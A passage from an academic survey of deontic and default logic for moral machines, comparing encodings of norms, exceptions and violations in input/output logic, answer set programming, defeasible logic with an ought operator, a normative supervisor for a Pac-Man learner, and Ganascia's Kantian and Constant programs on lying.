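Makinson and van der Torre's input/output logic keeps facts and requirements apart without an ought operator. A norm is a pair (A, B), where A is the condition and B is what the norm requires. The facts are the input. To compute the output, we find every norm whose condition follows from the facts, collect what those norms require, and add the logical consequences of those requirements, but not the facts themselves.

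With the norm (⊤, not lie) and the input "lie", the output is "not lie". The norm still applies, the lie doesn't become obligatory, and a program can detect the violation by comparing input with output. This encoding doesn't check whether the requirement is consistent with the facts, which is the check that blocked the default.

The same procedure cannot handle exceptions, though. If we add (murderer, lie) and the input is "murderer", the output contains both "lie" and "not lie", and everything follows. We need a way to choose among the norms, for example by taking the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent and using a ranking to pick between them. If the norm about murderers ranks higher, the output is "lie", as it should be. We could also require the output to be consistent with the *input*, which is reasonable if we want to know what an agent can still do. But then an input containing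 "lie" removes the norm against lying, and the original problem returns. A designer who wants the machine both to advise and to register violations has to run both versions, with and without this requirement.

Chisholm's puzzle gives much the same result as in the explicit encoding. The input "not H" meets the conditions of (⊤, H) and (not H, not N), so the output contains H, "not N" and their conjunction, which means that Jones still ought to turn up unannounced. Some versions feed the output back in, so that one duty can trigger another. H would then meet the condition of (H, N), and the output would contain both N and "not N". Parent and van der Torre think that if the facts show that an agent isn't fulfilling a duty, other duties that depend on it should not follow. The system needs a further restriction to block such duties.

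The cottage example is harder. When there is a fence, the norms (⊤, no fence) and (fence, white fence) produce a contradictory output. If the system resolves this as it resolved the murderer example, it drops one of the norms, although both are in force. Separating facts from requirements solves the lie example, but it does not by itself distinguish an exception from a norm about how to behave after a violation. Because facts do not carry over into the output, the system also can no longer derive the advice to wear a scarf.

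### An "unless" clause for exceptions only

Another approach is to change what can block a norm. Anything that contradicts the conclusion of a normal default blocks it, including a violation. In Reiter's general form, the justification could instead state only that there is no exception:

⊤ : not murderer / not lie

An ordinary lie does not contradict "not murderer", so it doesn't block this default, but the default's conclusion still contradicts the facts. If we apply the default, we get a contradiction, from which "murderer" follows, and this blocks the default. If we leave the default out, nothing blocks it, so it should have been applied. Since we can neither apply the default nor leave it out, the theory has no extension.

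The idea works if something keeps the conclusion separate from the facts. In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan use an operator to do this. Their obligations have the form "A should be the case if B is, unless C is", and they compare the "unless" clause to the justification in Reiter's defaults. If the clause lists only exceptions, an obligation still holds when it is violated.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* tries something similar without modal operators. It has one kind of rule for defaults and another for norms. Each step of a proof comes with two collections of sentences, and the step is legitimate only if every sentence in the first follows from the premises and none in the second does. One example is the religious rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes containing verses of scripture, unless it is night. The exception for night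 goes into the second collection. For norms, the paper defines *deontic extensions*, modelled on Witold Łukaszewicz's variant of Reiter's extensions.

Suppose we write the norm against lying in this style, with "murderer" as the listed exception. If only listed exceptions can block the norm, it still applies to an ordinary lie, and the theory can distinguish that lie from a lie to the murderer. If the premises must also not contradict the norm's conclusion, as in a normal default, then the lie blocks the norm as before. Separate rule types are useful either way, because they let designers mark "handover due → handover done" as a norm and "Friday → handover not done" as an expectation. But designers still have to decide which facts can block each kind of rule.

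### Obligations as constraints

The last proposal comes from answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose programs can be read as a restricted kind of default theory. Running a program produces one or more *answer sets*, which correspond to extensions. A program can contain constraints, which reject unwanted answer sets but add no conclusions. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing obligations as such constraints. To say that p is obligatory, one adds a constraint that rejects every answer set in which the program has not established p.

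Because a constraint only checks, nobody can infer from an obligation that people fulfil it. But a plain constraint would leave the program with no answer set as soon as somebody broke the norm. Gupta and colleagues therefore write each obligation so that it lapses under a stated condition. For the norm against lying, with the lie itself as the condition, their method gives

```
lie :- not -lie, not lie.
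lie.
```

The sign `:-` means "if", `-lie` means that there was definitely no lie, and `not` means that the program cannot establish what follows. The first line would make `lie` true because the program cannot establish it, which is impossible, so the program has to establish `-lie` instead, and this requirement is the obligation. The second line records the lie and so establishes `lie` independently. The first line then has no effect, and the only answer set contains `lie` and nothing that represents a norm.

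Gupta and colleagues describe this as dropping the obligation, "similar to what a human would do in such a situation". Prakken and Sergot's inland cottage owner, who still has to pay the fine, is a counterexample. Now write the exception for the murderer by the same method:

```
murderer :- not -lie, not murderer.
murderer.
```

The two programs have the same form. In each, a fact cancels the obligation, and nothing in the code shows whether that fact is an excuse or an offence. Gupta and colleagues' own programs also treat Jones's failure to help his neighbours, which breaks a norm, the same way they treat being served asparagus, which makes an exception to the norm against eating with your fingers.

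Their program resolves Chisholm's puzzle in the sense that it is consistent. It allows two possibilities, one in which Jones goes and tells his neighbours and one in which he does neither. However, they write the norms about telling as plain constraints, which do not lapse. If Jones stays at home and tells his neighbours that he is coming, the program has no answer set, although people do behave like that.

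One variant of their program at least records the failure, using a label, `ignore_obligation`, that becomes true when Jones does not go. They use similar labels in a longer example about a man who has borrowed a friend's car and ought to return it by noon. If he falls ill at eight and returns the car at two in the afternoon, the story has an answer set, which records that he failed to return it by noon. But if he is late for no reason, the story has no answer set, because nothing in the program supports that label. The program can therefore represent a failure only if it is excused. The designers could add a rule for laziness, but laziness would then cancel the obligation just as illness does.

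## What do systems that keep the ought operator gain?

The rules of default logic can contain any sentences, including ones with an ought operator, so a designer could use defaults and keep the operator. Prakken (1996), in *Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning*, recommends combining an existing nonmonotonic logic with an existing deontic logic. He finds limitations in the alternative, which is to develop a special nonmonotonic logic for ought-statements. His own example adds modal expressions to the language of Reiter's defaults. Schobbens (1996), in *Deontic reasoning*, summarises the same comparison. He names Horty's work as the case study for the special logic, and describes its limitations as inherent and absent from the combined approach.

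In the combined approach, the norms of Sartre's student become

country occupied → O(leave)

mother alone → O(not leave)

Standard deontic logic does not allow O(leave) and O(not leave) together, so each default blocks the other and there are two extensions. A review of *Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning* finds it odd that a system meant to analyse moral dilemmas should keep the principle that rules them out, but notes that Prakken defends this. The principle does not rule out dilemmas entirely, because it applies only within an extension. On the conflict account, the student still ought to leave and also ought to stay. But no single extension contains both oughts, so a default with the dilemma as its condition, such as "if somebody faces a dilemma, ask a colleague", would never apply.

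### An ought inside a conditional sentence

Nicholas Asher, Daniel Bonevac and Michael Morreau developed a theory that keeps the operator and also replaces the default rule with a sentence. They would write the norm about promises as

promise > O(C)

where C means that you hold the class and > means roughly "if …, then normally …". (This > has nothing to do with ranking.) The sentence is true at a possible world if O(C) holds in all the worlds that are suitable for judging, from that world, what happens when you promise.

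One may conclude O(C) from "promise" and "promise > O(C)", but only defeasibly. A counterexample is a world where you promised and the norm holds, but you are under no obligation. Such a world is *irregular* because it contains an exception to a general conditional. The inference is defeasibly valid if every counterexample has a more regular alternative in which the premises and the conclusion are all true. There is no such alternative for Sartre's student. A world where he ought to leave contains an exception to the norm about his mother, and a world where he ought to stay contains an exception to the norm about his country. Neither world is more regular, so neither obligation follows.

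This theory and Horty's both treat a reason as the condition of a norm that is met in the situation, and in both a reason leads to an ought unless something interferes. They differ on whether the O is written out and on whether the norm is a sentence or a rule. Some advantages come from having a sentence, though they may seem to come from the operator. For example, one can deny "promise > O(C)" because > is a connective and so forms a sentence, but one cannot deny the default promise → O(C), which is a rule, even though it also contains an O.

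Turning the norm into a sentence also gives it a truth value, which anyone persuaded by Jørgensen's puzzle will object to. The driving licence problem does not return, however, because > does not allow a strict inference from a false consequent to a false condition.

### What an operator lets one write

An ought operator makes it easy to write some normative statements that are awkward without one. A default theory can imitate most of them, usually with the exclusion device, in which Out(δ) removes the default δ from consideration.

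| Statement | With an operator | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A cottage by the sea may have a fence. | sea → not O(no fence) | sea → Out(δ), where δ is the norm against fences |
| Helping is optional. | ⊤ → not O(help) and not O(not help) | exclude every default that concludes "help" or "not help" |
| If somebody ought to pay and has not paid, send a reminder. | O(pay) and not paid → O(remind) | add a new sentence, such as "payment is due" |
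| There ought to be a duty to fit smoke alarms. | ⊤ → OO(alarm) | possible only if the duty is a matter of fact, such as a law |

An ought operator lets a system express permissions and denied obligations in the same way, because permitting a fence means denying that there ought to be no fence. A system without the operator can imitate this permission by excluding the norm against fences, written Out(δ), but this excludes only that norm. If the designers later add a second norm against fences, perhaps for a conservation area, Out(δ) leaves it in force. The conclusion "not O(no fence)" conflicts with both norms, and their ranking determines which prevails. Which approach is better depends on whether the permission was meant as an exception to one rule or to all of them.

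One can also call an act permitted whenever a default theory does not imply that it ought not to be done. This needs no operator in the rules, but it can permit an act merely because norms conflict. Suppose one law requires a hospital to disclose a file, another forbids it, and neither ranks higher. On the disjunctive account there is no ought either way, so the hospital may disclose the file or withhold it. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins single out the question of whether a defeasible deontic logic should derive permissions from conflicting norms. With explicit permissions, a program can at least distinguish a permission that somebody granted from one that results from an unresolved conflict.

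"Optional" is harder to express without an ought operator, because no state of the world corresponds to it. A default that concluded "you help" or "you do not help" would not express that helping is optional. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) uses Reiter-style defaults whose conclusions classify an act as obligatory, impermissible or optional. Its program infers which norms a person accepts from what the person has said. If your sister says "you must help me cook" and later "you cannot help me cook", the later remark blocks the inferences from the earlier one, so the program has to record each remark separately from the belief it infers.

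An ought operator lets a system make one duty depend on another. The designers of an operator-free system can do this too, by introducing the sentence "payment is due" and using it as the condition of a default about reminders. That sentence means the same as O(pay), "it ought to be that payment is made", but it lacks the operator's logic. The program will not infer that a duty to pay and apologise includes a duty to pay, or that a duty to pay conflicts with a duty not to pay, unless the designers add rules for this.

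**Oughts about oughts.** Cassano, Areces and Castro (2018), in *Reasoning About Prescription and Description Using Prioritized Default Rules*, build a default logic on top of standard deontic logic, much as Prakken recommends. Their grammar lets the ought operator O stand before any formula, including one that already begins with O. OO(alarm) is true when, in every ideal world, people ought to fit smoke alarms. A default theory without an operator can conclude "the law requires alarms", because what the law requires is a fact, but it can't express a moral duty this way. A program can still use the more expressive logic, since Cassano and colleagues also provide a proof procedure that always terminates.

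An ought operator also has its own logic. Cassano and colleagues apply theirs to the norms "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently". Both oughts are credulous conclusions, and no contradiction arises. But because killing gently is killing, another credulous conclusion is that the killer ought to kill. They acknowledge that people would not infer this, and they attribute it to the modal principles rather than to the defaults.

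### Owing somebody a horse

The medieval philosopher Jean Buridan described a puzzle that an ought operator does not solve. Suppose you have promised your neighbour a horse in return for a service, and you own only two horses, Blackie and Tawny. You don't owe her Blackie, because you could give her Tawny, and likewise you don't owe her Tawny. So you seem to owe her nothing.

Both encodings avoid this conclusion about what you owe. In the operator-free encoding the norm is

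promise → (Blackie or Tawny)

and the extension contains "you give her Blackie or Tawny" without containing either half. With an operator, O(Blackie or Tawny) is true if you give her a horse in every ideal world, though not necessarily the same horse.

Reasons are more difficult. You hand over Blackie, and somebody asks why. "Because I promised her a horse" is a perfectly good answer. Yet in both theories your promise is a reason to give her Blackie or Tawny, and not a reason to give her Blackie. The obvious remedy is to add two defaults:

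promise → Blackie

promise → Tawny

You can give her both horses, so both defaults are binding and you ought to give her both. If the conclusions are O(Blackie) and O(Tawny) instead, agglomeration gives the same result.

The theory of Asher, Bonevac and Morreau has an even worse problem. On that theory, "promise > O(Blackie)" implies "promise > O(Blackie or the plague)". If a reason to do one of two things is by default a reason to do each of them, your promise is then a reason to give your neighbour the plague. Horty's theory avoids this particular absurdity because a default does not generate further defaults with weaker conclusions.

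Perhaps the norm should specify exactly one horse:

promise → (Blackie and not Tawny)

promise → (Tawny and not Blackie)

The defaults now conflict, so there are two extensions, and the promise is a reason for each option. The disjunctive account correctly implies that you ought to give her exactly one horse, but the conflict account implies that you face a moral dilemma about which horse to give. The method also requires a definite number. "Develop your talents" leaves you a choice too, but it does not specify how many talents to develop.

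A more radical repair moves the act into the "if" part of a conditional. Let α mean that you meet the minimal demands of reason. The norm then becomes "if you promised a horse, then, other things being equal, if you give her Blackie or Tawny, α". A conditional with "or" in its condition covers each alternative separately, so giving her Blackie meets those demands and so does giving her Tawny, but it does not follow that you ought to give her both.

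This repair has two drawbacks. First, "Blackie" is logically equivalent to "Blackie and Tawny, or Blackie and not Tawny", so if the logic lets us swap equivalent sentences, giving your daughter both horses also counts as reasonable. Preventing this requires restricting such swaps or abandoning part of classical logic. Second, the repair breaks the link from reasons to oughts. If your daughter would like a horse, that is a reason to give her one, but it does not follow, even by default, that you ought to. This is plausible enough, but a machine that reasons this way needs some other source for its oughts.

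### Vaccination and a refused treatment

In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, Dennis and Perea del Olmo start from Horty's suggestion that simple oughts, such as "you ought to get vaccinated", hold by default. But they put the ought operator back into the rules. They use *defeasible logic*, which resembles default logic but has no extensions. The program accepts a conclusion if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it ranks below an applicable rule for it. If two rules oppose each other and neither outranks the other, the program accepts neither conclusion. Some rules, called *defeaters*, can block a conclusion but can't establish one.

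Their first case uses guidance on Covid-19:

o₁: ⊤ → O(get vaccinated)

o₂: ⊤ → O(wear a mask)

d₁: health contraindication → not O(get vaccinated)

d₂: mask exemption → not O(wear a mask)

d₃: not vaccinated → O(not go to work)

d₄: not vaccinated → O(not go to the pub)

df₁: key worker → not O(not go to work)

Rule d₁ ranks above o₁, d₂ above o₂, and the defeater df₁ above d₃. Ms C and Ms L are both unvaccinated, but Ms C is a key worker with a health contraindication. The program derives that both ought to wear a mask and ought not to go to the pub. For Ms L, it also derives that she ought to get vaccinated and ought not to go to work.

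The operator lets d₁ excuse Ms C from vaccination, as the guidance does. Without it, the default "health contraindication → not get vaccinated" would imply that she ought to stay unvaccinated. (A defeater or an exclusion would also avoid this.) She is still barred from the pub because d₄ depends only on whether she is vaccinated, which makes sense if the aim is to control infection. If the ban were a penalty, the designers could easily add O(get vaccinated) to the condition of d₄, since the logic allows oughts as conditions. The ban would then no longer apply to her.

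The second case concerns Mrs A, an 88-year-old whose haemoglobin has fallen from 12 to 4 in six months. She may have stomach bleeding, which would be fatal without treatment, but she refuses to be examined. Three rules about facts lead from low haemoglobin to anaemia, from anaemia to stomach bleeding, and from stomach bleeding to death. The others, slightly simplified, are:

death → O(treat)

O(treat) → O(examine)

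O(treat) → O(obtain consent)

O(examine) → O(obtain consent)

anaemia → not in her right mind

living will → in her right mind

not in her right mind → O(consult next of kin)

not in her right mind → no refusal

refusal → O(not treat)

The last rule is a defeater and ranks above the rules that produce duties for the doctor. The rule that cancels a refusal ranks above the defeater. The rule about living wills ranks above the one about anaemia.

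| What the program knows | What the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| low haemoglobin and anaemia | obtain consent, examine, treat, consult next of kin |
| the same, and Mrs A has refused | obtain consent, examine, treat, consult next of kin |
| the same, and she has a living will | nothing |

Predictions and duties do not interfere with each other in this theory, because only the duties contain the ought operator, O. The hospital robot had no such operator, so it could not tell a handover duty from a habit of leaving early.

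Two of the results call for some caution. In the second variation, it is unclear how the program lets doubts about Mrs A's capacity cancel her refusal, because the refusal is among the facts, and by the paper's definition of proof a defeasible rule cannot overturn a fact. In the third variation, the doctor has no duty to treat her, but the program does not conclude that the doctor ought *not* to treat her, because a defeater cannot establish a conclusion. If another program treated the absence of a prohibition as permission, it would allow the doctor to treat a patient who had validly refused. Replacing the defeater with an ordinary rule would have produced the prohibition.

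Dennis and Perea del Olmo acknowledge other weaknesses. The program lists "obtain consent" and "examine" together, without indicating that consent has to come first or that the duty to examine depends on whether the patient consents. If they made consent a condition of the duty to examine, they would need a separate rule for obtaining it. This would misrepresent the medical reasoning, in which the duty to examine creates the duty to ask for consent. Adding time points would help with the order, but they worry that this would make the rules hard for doctors and patients to read.

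The program also has trouble with plans. From "the government ought to enable international travel" and "vaccine passports enable international travel", it cannot infer that the government ought to introduce vaccine passports. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest that the logic should allow O(X) to follow from O(Y) and "if X, then Y". This is too strong as a general rule. If abolishing all border checks would also enable travel, it would follow that the government ought to abolish them. As with Buridan's horse, a duty to reach a goal is not a duty to take every route to it. Olson and colleagues similarly point out that "you must cook" does not mean that you must cook vegetables, because you could cook something else. Dennis and Perea del Olmo add that a logic of action may be needed, and an ought operator alone does not supply one.

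### A supervisor for a game-playing agent

The *normative supervisor* is a program that uses defeasible logic with an ought operator to restrict a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Before each move, the supervisor translates the agent's situation into facts, and a theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden. The agent then picks the most rewarding of the remaining actions. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor offers the actions that would go against the fewest rules.

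Its designers tested it on Pac-Man, a computer game in which the player collects food in a maze and can eat ghosts for extra points. They added a norm against eating ghosts. The results below are averages over 1,000 games with an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts.

| | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| With the supervisor | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |

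The agent won almost as often, and its score fell because it could no longer earn points from ghosts. Nearly all the remaining violations occurred when ghosts had trapped the agent and every move risked eating one. The designers also tried a norm that kept the agent out of whole regions of the maze. Because the supervisor enforces its norms even when they fit the task badly, the agent couldn't reach the food in those regions and lost every game.

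The theorem prover has to derive "do not move north" from "do not eat ghosts". The designers wrote this step as a rule that makes one duty depend on another. If the agent ought not to eat a ghost, and a vulnerable ghost is within reach to the north, it ought not to move north. The ought operator is convenient here, but a default theory could do without it. If the theory's facts, W, include "moving north now is eating a ghost", then "you do not move north" follows from "you do not eat a ghost" by ordinary logic. Defeasible logic does not reason backwards along its rules in this way, so the designers had to add the step themselves.

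The same method fails for positive duties. In another game, a travelling merchant has to negotiate when bandits attack. Unloading the goods counts as negotiating. Suppose that singing does too, so that either action would fulfil the duty. If O(negotiate) leads to both O(unload) and O(sing), the merchant has to do both but can perform only one action at a time.

A revision published in 2024 solves this by redefining a violation. The supervisor adds a proposed action to the facts and looks for anything that is provably obligatory but not provably true. If the merchant unloads, "negotiate" is provable, so there is no violation, and the same holds if he sings. The test depends on the operator because the program must be able to prove O(negotiate) without also proving "negotiate". In the operator-free encoding these are the same conclusion, so the test could never find a violation.

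The revision also counts how many norms an action breaks. Suppose the merchant ought to stay out of dangerous areas but has to pass through one, and bandits attack him there. An earlier version of the learner received the same penalty for any action that broke a norm, so it chose to fight, which was more profitable than unloading the goods. In the revision, fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one, so the learner has a reason to unload.

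### Operator or defeasibility?

Dennis and Perea del Olmo most value the ease of adding exceptions to a rule in their system, which comes from defeasibility rather than the ought operator. The operator makes the clearest difference when a program has to distinguish a duty from a fact about the same act, as when the supervisor looks for violations or one set of rules contains both norms and predictions.

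A simple operator is enough for these purposes. Both machine-ethics systems allow O only before an elementary sentence or its negation, so neither can express OO(alarm) or even O(Blackie or Tawny). They use O mainly as a label that separates what ought to be done from what is done, with a rule for conflicts between labels. They use hardly any of standard deontic logic. The reason to keep the operator in these systems is therefore the label, which a designer can use without accepting agglomeration or the other disputed principles of that logic.

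## How have hand-written default norms been proposed for moral machines?

A designer may hope to do without the ought operator if it serves a machine mainly as a label. *Some Technical Challenges in Designing an Artificial Moral Agent*, a chapter in a conference volume, makes the most direct proposal for doing so. It represents "you should do A" as the default ⊤ → A and derives O(A) from the extensions, much as Horty does. The chapter doesn't include a working program, but it describes the problems such a program would have to handle.

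### Five challenges

The chapter lists five challenges for anyone who designs a moral agent:

1. Which ethical theory should the agent use?
2. How can it represent moral dilemmas?
3. How can it rank its obligations strictly, and still adjust the ranking to the context?
4. How can it withdraw a moral conclusion when it learns something new?
5. Which practical conditions have to hold before it is obliged to act?

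Default logic is meant to deal with all but the first, which no logic can settle. The chapter adopts an ethics of duty because it seems odd to speak of a robot's good character and hopeless to compute and rank the consequences of every possible action. The chapter describes the choice as somewhat arbitrary, but it still matters for a machine that has to explain itself. Consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists will mostly agree that you should keep your promises, but they give different reasons. The people who deal with the machine may therefore accept what it did but reject its reason.

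**Dilemmas.** Under the chapter's definition, O(A) follows if ⊤ → A is a default and A belongs to at least one extension. This is the conflict account with the added restriction that a default must command A. The restriction avoids the absurd result that the child ought to be drowning, because no default commands drowning. But the duty not to lie still disappears once somebody has lied.

In the chapter's drowning child example, the O returns to the notation. The two defaults appear as O(L), for saving lives, and O(P), for keeping promises, and the conflict between them as "O(P) implies O(not L)" and "O(L) implies O(not P)". Including the O affects whether the defaults conflict. If they conclude L and P, the fact that you can't do both is enough to produce two extensions. If they conclude O(L) and O(P), they conflict only if O(L) rules out O(not L). Standard deontic logic excludes dilemmas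 by this principle, and the chapter's main criticism of that logic is that it excludes them. Without the principle, all four oughts would belong to a single extension.

**Rankings.** A self-driving car may be unable to avoid killing either a pedestrian or its occupant. The duties to save each of them come from the same norm, "save human life", so ranking norms doesn't help. The car can't refuse to choose, and the chapter regards tossing a coin as legally unacceptable. It concludes that designers apparently have to put all obligations in a strict order, which here would mean ranking the two people. Default logic can represent such a ranking but doesn't help designers find one. If they did rank every pair of conflicting obligations, they would have no dilemmas left to represent, so progress on the third challenge reduces the need to solve the second.

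Some people have tried to find the ranking by asking the public. *Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2018) discusses an online experiment in which millions of people judged what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Most wanted it to kill one person rather than five. Most also wanted it to spare the young over the old, women over men, and people of high status over people of low status. Wright considers these results largely irrelevant, because a machine whose decisions affect other people should follow just laws rather than the ethical preferences of any one group.

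Wright's own approach comes from Kant, who held that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Justice then requires a consistent system of duties, so if two legal duties conflict, we should revise them rather than conclude that the agent must break one. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright therefore wants a logic that exposes conflicts so that people can qualify the rules that produce them. On this view, if a theory has two extensions, the lawmakers have more work to do. That is sensible while the car is being designed, but a car whose brakes have just failed has to act before anyone can revise the rules.

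A default norm doesn't apply when the agent is unable to follow it, and this requires no extra rule about duties. If you can't reach the river, you don't save the child. That fact contradicts the default's conclusion, "you save the child", and so blocks the default. As in the example of the lecturer and his bus, nobody has to rule out every obstacle beforehand.

The chapter's example of an exception is different, since it says you need not go into the water if the police are already at the scene. "The police are at the scene" does not contradict "you save the child", so it does not block ⊤ → you save the child. The comparison with birds is misleading here because an ostrich can't fly, whereas someone with an excuse for not helping may help anyway. The designers therefore need a further rule, such as one that removes the norm from consideration when the police have arrived.

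### Tom the spy

The chapter also gives a counterexample to its own proposal. Tom is a human being, and human beings ought to tell the truth. He is also a spy, and spies routinely lie, or at least aren't required to be truthful. Intuitively, being a spy matters more here than being human, so Tom isn't required to tell the truth. But default logic produces two extensions and no reason to prefer either.

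Ranking the norm for spies above the norm for human beings would mean that Tom should also lie to his doctor about his health, and to his wife about whether he will pick up their son from school. We need a way to tell when his being a spy is relevant, but according to the chapter, relevance cannot be codified in logic and implemented in software.

This conclusion is stronger than the example supports. Designers could replace "Tom is a spy" with "Tom is a spy and an enemy agent is questioning him". The doctor and the wife would then no longer be a problem, but designers would still have to handle the enemy agent who asks Tom whether the building is on fire. They can write down each such case once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can know when the list is complete.

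The chapter's remedy is to keep the machine in a microworld, AI researchers' term for a small domain that people can describe completely. It conjectures that default norms would work there, but says only testing a real system could show this. It cites the success of face and voice recognition as evidence, but this support is weak because those systems learn from examples rather than follow hand-written rules.

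Hand-written rules can miss exceptions even in a narrow domain. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) recalls a talk about software secretaries that managed people's diaries and travel. They worked well technically, but one of them phoned its owner at three in the morning to report that his ten o'clock flight would be late. Passing on such news is normally helpful, and presumably no one had written an exception for the middle of the night.

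Law may be a better candidate than ethics for a domain that people can describe in full. Wright points out that you have a moral duty to keep your promises in general, but a legal duty to keep only those that meet public criteria such as offer, acceptance and consideration. Criteria of this kind should be easier to write as rules. A legal duty also leaves motives aside, so a machine can fulfil it without our having to decide whether it acts from respect for the moral law. (Courts also use standards such as "reasonable care", which are no easier to spell out than a moral norm.)

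### The norms of driving

Kayser and Nouioua, in *Representing Knowledge about Norms*, tried a domain of about the right size, the short accident reports that drivers send to their insurers. They wanted a program to read a report and identify the cause that a human reader would identify. Such a program only judges other people's conduct, but it needs the same norms as a machine that chooses its own actions. These norms include unwritten expectations about how people drive as well as the highway code, because readers rely on both.

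They write strict rules as ordinary implications and rules with exceptions as Reiter's defaults, and they put no modal operator in front of sentences. Instead they have a predicate, Must. "Must(F, X, t)" means that driver X has to bring about F at stage t of the story. The norm about lanes, with its exception, is

X is moving at t : Must(normal lane, X, t) [X is not overtaking at t]

The square brackets add a condition to the justification. The program concludes that X must be in the normal lane if this is consistent with what it accepts and it is also consistent that X is not overtaking.

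A second default connects duties with expectations. If X must bring about F at one stage, the program infers by default that F holds at the next stage. When a driver breaks a norm, the facts block this inference but leave the duty in place, as in the explicit encoding.

One report shows how the rules work together. Driver A is slowly turning right when driver B comes the other way, partly in A's lane because B is overtaking a parked vehicle. A stops at once. B, who is going faster, can't stop and scrapes along A's bumper. The reasoning runs as follows:

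1. B is overtaking, so the norm about lanes does not apply to B.
2. Vehicles that meet head-on in the same lane must both stop. A does and B does not.
3. Braking brings a car to a stop in time only if it is going fairly slowly, and B was not. B was therefore *unable* to stop. Kayser and Nouioua call such a failure a derived anomaly, meaning that something earlier must explain it.
4. Anyone who must stop at one stage must have been going slowly enough at the stage before. B could have braked then and didn't. This is the basic anomaly, the cause of the accident.

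With the operator-free default "vehicles head-on → B stops", by contrast, B's inability to stop would contradict the conclusion and cancel the duty, leaving nothing to trace back to the earlier speeding. Letting inability block a norm is reasonable for a swimmer on the wrong side of a fence, but it gives the wrong result for drivers who have made themselves unable to do what they must.

Kayser and Nouioua analysed 60 crash reports by hand and wrote about 100 rules that lead to the same cause human readers find. They say this result is not yet meaningful, because they wrote the rules after studying the same reports. The inference engine was also unfinished. They had shown roughly how many rules a small domain might need, but not that the rules would work on a new crash.

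### A norm and its exception as a program

Programmers who want to run default norms today can use answer set programming, which has efficient solvers. Take a version of the old question of what to say when somebody asks where your friend is hiding:

```
asked.
tell_truth :- asked, not undeserving.
tell_lie :- asked, undeserving.
undeserving :- truth_kills.
```

- Line 1 is a fact: somebody has asked you.
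- Line 2 is the norm. If somebody asks, you tell the truth, unless the program can establish that the questioner does not deserve it.
- Line 3 covers the exception, in which you lie.
- Line 4 says who is undeserving, namely a questioner to whom the truth would lead to a murder.

An *answer set* is a set of sentences that passes a test much like the one for extensions. To test a candidate set S, we first delete every rule that contains "not X" for some X in S. We then remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, since S satisfies them. Finally, we apply those rules, starting from the facts, until nothing new appears. If the result is exactly S, then S is an answer set.

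The rules have only one answer set, S = {asked, tell_truth}. "Undeserving" is not in S, so we cross out "not undeserving" and line 2 becomes "tell the truth if asked". The rules then yield only "asked" and "tell_truth", which are exactly the members of S.

If we add the fact `truth_kills.`, the only answer set becomes {asked, truth_kills, undeserving, tell_lie}. Because "undeserving" is in this set, the test deletes line 2, and "tell_truth" no longer follows although the line is still in the program. In Reiter's notation, line 2 is the default

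asked : not undeserving / tell the truth

which is not a normal default, since its justification mentions only the exception. The designers can add further exceptions by writing more rules for "undeserving", and they never have to touch line 2 or state a ranking.

### Aristotle, Kant and Constant on the lie

Kant and the writer Benjamin Constant disagreed about this case in the 18th century. Kant held that you must tell the truth even to the murderer, while Constant held that you owe the truth only to those who deserve it. Ganascia wrote an answer set program for each of them and a third for Aristotle, and tested the programs with the solver smodels. The programs contain no ought operator, but they use a predicate, `act`, to mark what a person is to do, so they too have a label of a sort.

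The Aristotelian program chooses an action that is not unjust, roughly one whose worst consequence is no worse than that of the alternatives. Ganascia encodes murder as a consequence of telling the truth, and adds rules that lying and murder are each worse than anything they aren't better than. Half of the resulting answer sets contain telling the truth and half contain lying. To exclude telling the truth, he has to add that lying is better than murder, a preference he says nothing in the program justifies.

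The consequences also have to be entered by hand. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* goes further by adding a model of events and causes to answer set programming, and applies this model to the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect.

The Kantian program does not weigh consequences. If the agent "I" adopts the maxim of lying when asked, so does everybody else. Nobody whose maxim is to lie can be trusted, and the program is meant to reject any answer set in which nobody can be trusted. The agent therefore has to tell the truth, and the friend dies. The program still allows for actual liars, since adding that Peter lies to murderers only means that nobody trusts Peter.

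The published rules appear to contain a misplaced "not". They classify a world as ideal if somebody is *not* trusted, and then reject every world that isn't ideal. A solver would apply these rules as written, so it would exclude a society of honest people and accept a society of liars.

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Thomas Powers (2006) had already compared three views of how a machine might apply Kant's categorical imperative: as a plain test of consistency, as commonsense practical reasoning that uses nonmonotonic logic, and as a search for coherence that resembles the revision of beliefs. In his earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, he worries that a consistency test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. Ganascia's program supports this worry. Universal lying contradicts nothing in it until he adds the requirement that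 people be able to trust somebody, so the case against lying comes entirely from that requirement.

The program for Constant resembles the four lines above, except that it works out who is undeserving. A questioner does not deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling it is worse than a lie. Every answer set now contains the lie, and Ganascia points out that he never had to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend. This is true, but the preference is now built into the rule for who deserves the truth. The values are still those of the Aristotelian program, in which murder is worse than lying and lying is also worse than murder. The rule checks only whether the murder is worse than the lie, so the tie does not affect the result.

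Ganascia expects such programs to clarify the assumptions of ethical theories, and they do, at least for a reader who reads them line by line. Wright considers Ganascia's encoding of the conflict between truthfulness and philanthropy flawed because it does not sufficiently distinguish duties that the law may enforce from duties of virtue, or prioritize the former. Wright's thesis works through the same case in answer set programming, giving priority to the duties that the law may enforce. Answer set programming can express both versions, so running the programs will not settle which is right.

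### How long does the reasoning take?

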